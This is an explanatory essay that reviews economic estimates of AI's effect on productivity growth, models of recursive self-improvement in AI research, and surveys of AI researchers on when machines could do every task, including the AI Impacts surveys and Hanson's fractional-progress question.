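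In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected gains for 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Their earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, gave a range of 0.25 to 0.6 points. The two papers may differ in method and in the countries they cover, so better AI may not explain the whole increase.

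Researchers have now also directly measured what AI can do at work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on examples of 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. People with experience of each job scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored 7 or higher, ranging from about 50% in legal work to 69% in the written parts of installation and repair. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

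Models were only about 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task ten times as long, so newer models improved on short and long tasks together. If the trend continues, frontier models would complete 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario because limits on compute or slower algorithmic progress could interrupt the trend.

These results suggest that the exposed tasks are becoming more automatable, but they don't measure how much of the economy those tasks make up, because the list already excluded any task on which GPT-4 estimated that AI would save less than 10% of the time. A 60% success rate also doesn't save 60% of the labour, because someone has to find the failed answers. To use the new measurements in Acemoglu's formula, an economist would still need to know how much labour the checking takes.

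Some estimates start from past growth or investment trends rather than a list of tasks. Aghion and Bunel also made an outside-view forecast, in which AI raises productivity growth by as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s (1.3 points a year) or as much as information technology did in the United States between 1996 and 2007 (0.8 points). In the abstract of a talk for MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel described an estimate based on trends in investment in software, data and other intangible assets. It gives up to 1 point in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Both forecasts are for output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment, so they should be somewhat higher than TFP estimates. Even so, all of these figures except Haskel's 0.3 for Europe are closer to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 than to Acemoglu's 0.07.

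### Letting AI do research

All the task-based figures above are for a temporary boost to growth. Once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, costs stop falling and growth returns to its old rate. Growth would rise permanently only if AI sped up the discovery of new ideas, an effect Aghion and Bunel deliberately left out. They said this could make their figure a lower bound, although weak competition among AI suppliers could make the actual gain smaller. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, objects that Acemoglu dismissed the effect on research in a single sentence while claiming to cover AI's economic impact as a whole. The criticism is fair for a forecast that runs for decades, but the omission matters less over ten years because new ideas also take time to spread.

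*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the models that include much wider automation. Today, doubling the number of machines doesn't double output, because there are no extra workers to use them. If AI could do nearly every job, the economy could build workers as well as machines, and doubling both would double output. Some of the AI workers would do research, which would restore the loop between output and ideas that Davidson thinks broke when richer families began having fewer children.

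Erdil and Besiroglu found that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. But they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about one half, even assuming AI automates nearly everything. Regulation or weaker incentives to invest could slow the process, and no one has tested the models in conditions close to those of the prediction.

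### Weak links

The main economic argument against a growth explosion is that the tasks AI can't do would limit growth. Suppose making a product takes ten steps of an hour each, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly and for free. A worker who used to finish one product in ten hours can now finish ten in the same time, but making AI better at those nine steps adds nothing more. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2025) that weak links like the tenth step would restrain a growth explosion.

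The example also shows why Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a fairly weak objection. A tenfold increase in output spread over twenty years is growth of about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary even if growth then stopped. If AI could do only five of the ten steps, output would double, which is about 3.5% a year over the same period. The size of the boost therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do the last few tasks.

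It also depends on how far plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the ten-step example σ is zero, because extra work on nine steps can't replace any of the tenth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applied the same idea to AI research, in a model whose mechanics he describes as almost identical to Jones and Tonetti's. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and the number of human researchers is fixed, total research can never exceed

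(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the researchers would produce alone. Take α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. At that value of σ, total research is the harmonic mean of the output on each task. Researchers who once covered every task can now concentrate on half of them, so output there rises from 1 to 2. If AI produces 20 on each of the other tasks, the total is 2/(1/2 + 1/20), or about 3.6. If AI produces 200, the total is 3.96. It never passes 4, however much AI produces.

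| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |

Tadepalli used 0.61 in his calculations. The ceiling at 90% automation is almost four times as high at 0.61 as at 0.5, so a small error in σ can change the conclusion about whether weak links hold back research or hardly matter. Evidence on σ is poor, and one attempt to estimate how well AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power was inconclusive.

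Growth estimates based on today's tasks are likely to be too low because they leave out abilities that AI doesn't have yet or that nobody has measured. Estimates that assume full automation are likely to be too high if they leave out the work that remains slow. Averaging the two doesn't correct either error, because they assume different levels of AI capability. Acemoglu estimated what tools like those of 2023 would do over ten years, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu asked what would follow if AI could do almost everything. Even if both answers are right, we still don't know how quickly AI will advance from the first level to the second.

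### How strong the feedback is now

That question depends partly on whether AI is already speeding up AI research enough to keep the process going. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out what it would take for this loop to sustain itself, meaning that progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Automating all of AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

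Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than one:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. For the first quantity, they assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research inputs also triple, which gives a return of 1. For the third, past models suggest that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. Nobody has measured the second quantity well, so they calculated that it would have to be 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each extra point.

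If a new model scores one point higher and makes researchers 15% more productive, algorithms end up about 15% more efficient than they would have been. That adds roughly another point, and the process repeats with gains of the same size. If the first point raises productivity by only 9%, the next gain is about 0.6 points and the one after that about a third of a point, so the boost to progress fades with each round.

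Cunningham and colleagues derived the 9% from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown any clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to meet the threshold, and they think even fourfold is very likely too high. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain corresponds only loosely to the 16-point difference.

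The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, with research inputs still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the loop would already meet. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the most recent points may be worth more. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

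Tadepalli's calculation is similarly close. In his model, AI has to learn a growing share of research tasks and also get more work out of each unit of compute, and neither can replace the other. The feedback becomes explosive only if both have a return above 1. He estimated returns of about 3.5 for the first and 1.07 for the second, but his uncertainty was wide enough that either could be below 1. When he drew values at random from those ranges, the feedback became explosive in 49% of cases. That share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

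His model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, so that 49% is not a forecast of how likely an explosion is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If experiments remain essential, automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for results. Some gains also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient.

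Another limit is the time each round of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that AI capability can't grow to infinity by a fixed date, as output does on Roodman's curve, unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If building and testing a better system always took at least a month, there could be no more than twelve rounds in a year, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

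### What the productivity figures show

US productivity grew well in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in output per hour at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, which the bureau later revised to 5.2%. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, using the bureau's figures, reported an annual rate of 2.8% in the fourth quarter and average productivity 2.2% higher in 2025 than in 2024.

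The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the third-quarter jump in productivity to heavy investment in AI, but a single quarter can't support that claim, and the same report puts productivity growth over the year to that quarter at only 1.9%. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns against reading much into quarterly swings but notes generally firm growth since late 2022. That longer trend is more informative than the jump, but AI can hardly have started it, because ChatGPT was only just coming out at the time.

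Economists can't use even the longer trend to tell most of the task-based estimates apart. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with the fourth-quarter increase, this raised average productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. That change of 0.2 points is nearly three times the yearly effect Acemoglu expects from AI. An effect of 0.7 or 0.9 points should eventually stand out, but economists would still have to separate it from the effects of other causes. Output per hour also rises when companies invest more in equipment, including data centres, whereas Acemoglu's formula is about TFP.

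Industry figures would be a better test, because Filippucci and colleagues expect the largest gains in knowledge-based services and the smallest in manual work. A rise that came mainly from construction would count against AI as the explanation. Reports from firms also suggest that most of any effect is still to come. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

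None of these figures rules out a feedback loop inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without becoming much better at other work in the economy. Research could then accelerate for some time before national output did.

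## Asking AI researchers for dates

Growth models don't give a date for AI that can do almost everything, so forecasters often ask AI researchers. AI Impacts has been doing this the longest, with four surveys since 2016. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

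### From three guesses to a distribution

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by what they have published. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could find contact details for who had published the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered only two of those conferences and had 738 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, it tests the questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and it pays respondents to get more replies.

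*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, sets out in full the two definitions used in the date questions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

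Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half start from the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half start from fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. For HLMI, the years are 10, 20 and 40, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

The organisers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, whose density t years from now is

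t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches or shrinks it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The chance of arrival within ten years is the area under the curve from zero to ten. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't fit all three points exactly.

The organisers combine the answers by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year and finding the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose three people give probabilities of 90%, 55% and 5% for arrival within thirty years. The average is 50%, so the group's date is thirty years away, even though one person thinks arrival by then is very likely and another thinks it is very unlikely.

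The choice of curve affects the later dates most. A gamma distribution's cumulative probability always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the belief that the milestone may never happen. If a respondent gives FAOL a 20% chance within fifty years and says nothing about later years, the shape of the curve determines the date at which that person's probability reaches 50%.

### Four surveys

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
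|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, when the answers were about 21 months old. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents as authors at top AI venues. The 2024 figures in the table come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

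The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Inviting authors from more venues in 2023 doesn't explain the shift, because they gave similar answers to authors from the original two.

Answers about narrower milestones moved much less. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for 32 of these tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 moved later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move. Even so, it is odd that the date for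 HLMI moved so much more than the dates for individual tasks. Researchers may have changed their minds mainly about the hardest tasks, or their HLMI answers may reflect a general mood more than a view of what remains to be done.

### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

Anyone who thinks machines can do every task should think they can do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Yet in all four surveys, the date for FAOL has been more than fifty years later than the date for HLMI. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves. But random groups of several hundred people should hold roughly the same views, which means most of the difference comes from the questions.

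Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. If respondents understood both questions to be about the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers without changing the substance. But they may not have understood them that way. The preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests several ways in which the questions could differ in practice:

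- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL answers may therefore allow for wars and other disasters.
- Before dating FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.
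- Some may have answered FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction.

The questions about particular jobs probably matter a good deal. As in the planning fallacy, someone asked about "every task" can overlook the hard ones, and naming the last job to be automated makes them difficult to overlook. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which are close to their own work and whose difficulties they know best. Asking a random group about FAOL without the earlier questions would test this explanation.

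The gap is also much smaller at the 10% level. In 2023 the respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the distant future, where respondents have the least evidence and the forecasts depend more on the fitted curves.

Other answers suggest that the gap isn't a considered belief about jobs. AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions thirty years after HLMI, and the median answer in 2023 was 60%. But according to the 50% dates, full automation would still be nearly forty years away at that point. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected the world to stay normal for two generations while machines did AI research better and more cheaply than people. He concluded that they were choosing not to think about it too hard.

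Answers about a single milestone also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate. One possible reason for the gap is that asking for the year when HLMI is 90% likely encourages people to assume it will arrive within a foreseeable time, whereas people given a list of years can assign low probabilities to all of them.

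### What inconsistent answers show

These differences are strong evidence that many respondents had no definite date in mind before AI Impacts asked them. If they had already worked one out, the form of the question would matter little. Readers therefore have good reason not to treat 2047 or 2042 as accurate to within a few years. The large sample doesn't solve this problem, because it gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but opinions were as spread out in 2023 as before.

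The differences don't prove that researchers know little about AI. A roboticist may know exactly why folding laundry is hard but have no practice turning that knowledge into a probability for 2043. In an extreme case from a related study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which the preprint cites, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was put and whether it came with examples of unlikely events. AI researchers have more training with numbers, so the phrasing and examples probably affect their estimates less.

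Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost the same. If a question makes everyone answer twenty years too late in both 2022 and 2023, subtracting one date from the other removes that error. The forecast dates for both HLMI and FAOL moved much earlier between those surveys. Even the fixed-years group's figure of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. So researchers had changed their minds, although this doesn't show whether they had learned something important or were reacting to a year of exciting products.

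The HLMI date has moved earlier with each new survey, by 1, 13 and 5 years. That is a hint that researchers have been too slow to update. Someone who has weighed the evidence well should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, because the forecast should already include any revision they could predict. But three revisions are too few to establish that researchers update too slowly, and the first was tiny.

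AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing the answers to one year. Its analysis treats tasks and occupations together and gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range is less useful for planning than a single date, but it better represents what the respondents said.

### Who enters the field and who answers

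People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to make a career of it, so Sarma and colleagues list over-optimism about the field's potential as a possible selection effect. This is plausible but hard to measure among conference authors, because nobody knows what they would have thought about AI in another profession. Many of them also work on narrow problems that don't require belief in human-level AI.

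It is easier to study who chooses to reply. A commenter on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that, with a response rate of 15%, researchers who weren't worried about AI could have skewed the results by ignoring the survey. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. It also says that 15% is normal for a survey this size, and that another recent survey of AI researchers that recruited similarly had a 4% response rate.

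AI Impacts also looked up people who hadn't replied and compared them with those who had. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of those invited, so this can't have shifted the averages much. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall date slightly earlier.

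These checks can't detect nonrespondents who look like the respondents on paper but hold different views. The objection also applies mainly to answers on risk, where it is clear who might want to take part. It is less obvious whether someone who expects HLMI in 2035 is more or less likely to fill in a questionnaire than someone who expects it in 2085.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are a more serious gap. Those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, and according to Portfolio, the survey organisers think company staff are probably under-represented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. If the same difference applies to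 dates, the surveys are missing some of the people who expect the earliest dates. But 25 interviews are too few to show how much including them would change the average.

### Company leaders and commercial interest

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates than conference authors. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising a forecasting panel, reports that industry leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel's experts expected considerably less progress than the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for HLMI was 13 years after the latest date in the leaders' range.

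Commercial interest is an obvious explanation, since a company that seems close to human-level AI can more easily attract investors and staff. But leaders also see unpublished results from their own laboratories. Either would lead people inside the companies to give earlier dates than people outside, so we can't tell from the difference alone which explanation is right. Similarly, the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed may be less sceptical because of what they have seen, because they own company shares, or because sceptics prefer to work elsewhere. Academics may not be neutral either, because rapid progress at companies could make their own research matter less.

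Part of the difference may come from definitions. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. An executive who predicts human-level AI may mean a program that does most office work well. Such a program could exist in 2028 even if HLMI does not arrive before the 2040s.

A small recent survey shows how much a looser definition can matter. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and a further 19% expected it in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought that AGI already existed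 or would within five years. A survey this small is weak evidence about the whole field, and it took place almost two years after the latest AI Impacts survey. Still, it makes it risky to assume that researchers now differ greatly from company leaders on AGI just because they did on HLMI in 2024.

Distance from the technology may also have the opposite effect. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the organisers of another survey, who found more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI than among the company leaders, evangelists and self-proclaimed experts in the public debate. They summed this up as "distance lends enchantment". This fits the gap between leaders and conference authors, but it fits less well with the interviews, in which the company researchers were the less sceptical group. Closeness to the technology doesn't seem to predict someone's forecast by itself.

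### Forecasting skill

AI researchers can understand how AI works without being good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly, and that their respondents have no special training in forecasting. Someone who has spent ten years improving image recognition may also know little about chip supply, investment or regulation, all of which affect how fast AI advances.

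This lack of training doesn't necessarily make researchers' dates too early. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, the same question about METR's tests of how long a software task AI can complete. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The superforecasters had the best forecasting records and gave the earliest date, so moving the experts' date later to correct for optimism would have put it further from the superforecasters' date.

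A related suspicion is that experts always predict human-level AI at a date near enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to check soon. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that over a third of them placed human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. AI Impacts later found that this second result was based on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction as one that separated experts from non-experts.

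That error doesn't affect the clustering, but that finding is weaker than it first appears, because most of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year band. People who expect human-level AI in several centuries also have little reason to publish a date, so public predictions will include too many near ones. AI Impacts avoids this problem by asking everyone on its list.

The 2016 survey put HLMI 45 years ahead. The same gap in 2024 would have given 2069, but the 2024 survey gave 2042, so the date has moved closer instead of receding. That date was still 18 years away, which is inside Armstrong and Sotala's band. If surveys in the 2030s also put HLMI about 18 years ahead, the suspicion that the date keeps receding will look much better founded.

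### Reasons to ask anyway

Averaging helps when individual errors are unrelated. If one researcher is too impressed by a new model and another is too discouraged by a failed experiment, their mistakes partly cancel, and the average of thousands of answers can be more accurate than almost any single answer. Averaging doesn't remove an error that most respondents share, such as a tendency to give later dates when given fixed years. AI Impacts helps by asking in several ways and publishing the differences, because a survey with only one wording would have hidden the effect of wording and looked more reliable without being so.

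Researchers also know details that outsiders would struggle to collect, such as which problems have resisted many attempts and which methods have stopped improving. In its FAQ, AI Impacts adds that governments can't avoid guessing about AI, because deciding whether to regulate it now or wait already depends on a guess about how soon it will become powerful. AI Impacts thinks the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

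The best reason to ask researchers may be that they know about unpublished results. A researcher may know that a method works months before a forecaster who extrapolates from public data. But the surveys capture less of this knowledge than they could, because they under-represent staff at the companies that hold much of it. The latest answers also took 21 months to publish, by which time most of any remaining advantage was gone.

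## Asking AI researchers how far their own field has come

Researchers can also estimate how much of the work they have already done, which may be easier than guessing when they will finish. In *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 blog post, Hanson proposed asking people with twenty years' experience in a branch of AI what share of the distance to human ability that branch had covered in that time, and whether progress was speeding up. Most people he asked over the next five years said 10% or less. At that pace, human-level AI would be centuries away.

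### Hanson's question and the answers he got

Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, and compared the field with the one he had left. The demonstration that most impressed him was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true. Hanson thought this was good for such a hard problem, but it was far below what a person can do. He guessed that the probability-related areas he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

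He kept asking people he met at workshops and talks, and added their answers to the post until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise a researcher could pick out the problems that AI had since solved and call those the field.

The last column below extends each answer at a constant rate.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
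|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others at UAI | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
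| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
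| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now past it | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

The sum is short. If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in *T* years, the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years, and *T* of those have already passed:

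years left = *T*/*f* − *T*

For 5% in 20 years, that is 400 − 20 = 380 years. Because the share is in the denominator, small differences between low answers change the result a lot. An answer of 4% would give 480 years and 6% would give 313, yet probably nobody can tell 4% from 6%.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median for Hanson's sample at 372 years from 2020, and a 5% answer from 2012 gives the same figure. This estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson expected it to take longer because he thought a broadly capable system would need human-level ability in most subfields. It could take less time if a few subfields were enough.

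Peter Norvig, an AI researcher whom Hanson asked in 2014, is missing from the table because he gave no percentage of his own. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He added that search engines were far better than people at finding every relevant page, but still had far to go in answering deeper questions. His answer is informative, but there is no obvious way to convert it into a percentage of the distance covered.

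The answers about acceleration are more mixed than Hanson's first results suggested. Of the nine people who addressed the question, three saw a steady pace, four saw progress speeding up and two saw it slowing down. (The summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one report of acceleration, although the table beneath it lists four.) The three who saw a steady pace all answered in 2012. Three of the four who saw acceleration answered in 2015 or 2016, and placed it within the previous two to five years. With so few people this could be chance, but it looks as though the pace was changing while Hanson was still collecting answers.

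Open Philanthropy complained that Hanson had surveyed the people he "happened to ask" rather than choosing participants by an objective criterion. He also asked them in conversation, and they may have known what he thought.

### Why Hanson trusted the answers

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson based his preference for this question on construal-level theory, a psychological theory according to which people think abstractly about distant things, trusting simple theories too much and neglecting messy details, but see the difficulties in things that are close. He gave the example of someone who feels sure of having a happy marriage one day but much less sure that their present relationship will get through next week, although a happy marriage is made up of such weeks.

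A question about when machines will do everything invites the first kind of thinking. But a researcher who has spent twenty years on one set of problems knows which ones no one has solved. Hanson also thought that long experience kept people from reading too much into a single success. After the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, a newcomer might think machines were close to doing everything, while a veteran could list the simplifications that made Go easier than most problems outside a game.

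Construal-level theory gives a reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't clearly show that they are too early. The forum entry *near far thinking* lists confident predictions among the features of distant thinking, and a confident prediction can be too early or too late. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* argues that AI and nuclear fusion feel far off in time partly because they feel abstract and unfamiliar. If so, this effect could make researchers' dates too late. The essay advises widening a forecast in both directions when you know little, which seems right.

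Hanson considered past experience a good basis for projection only while the field's problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. In 2019 he thought they still were, because the current boom seemed much like earlier ones, when people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had already changed the field's tools and incentives, then answers about the years from 1992 to 2012 deserve less weight.

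### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put a version of Hanson's question to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each person named the area they had worked in longest and said for how long. They then considered three levels of progress: where the area was when they started (A), where it was now (B), and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level ability at the tasks it studies (C). The fractional-progress question asked what share of the distance from A to C the area had covered. A second question asked whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

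AI Impacts received 111 answers and set aside those that put an area at or beyond human level, which left 107. It then applied Hanson's sum, using each person's own number of years, and counted the time left from 2020:

| Group | People | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents in 2016 | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 |
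| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |
| Hanson's informal sample | about 15 | 372 |

The overall figure is about a tenth of Hanson's. Hanson suggested the gap arose because he asked only people with at least twenty years in a field, and the 142-year figure for that group in the survey partly supports this. But the group had only eight people, too few to say much about veterans in general, and its median is still well under half of Hanson's. His sample also included subfields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in the 2016 survey.

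Researchers who agree about the facts could still give different forecasts if they have worked in the field for different lengths of time. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in its first fifteen years and another 15% in the next five, leaving 80% to go. A researcher who was there from the start has seen an average of one percentage point a year, and at that rate the rest would take 80 years. One who arrived five years ago has seen three points a year, which gives about 27 years. Both calculations are correct, but they average over different periods, and the newcomer's average is closer to the current pace.

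*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the main paper on the survey, reports that 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career and 10% thought it had been faster in the first. The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Their answers are good evidence that progress in machine learning felt faster in those last few years, but they can't show whether the field had been accelerating for decades.

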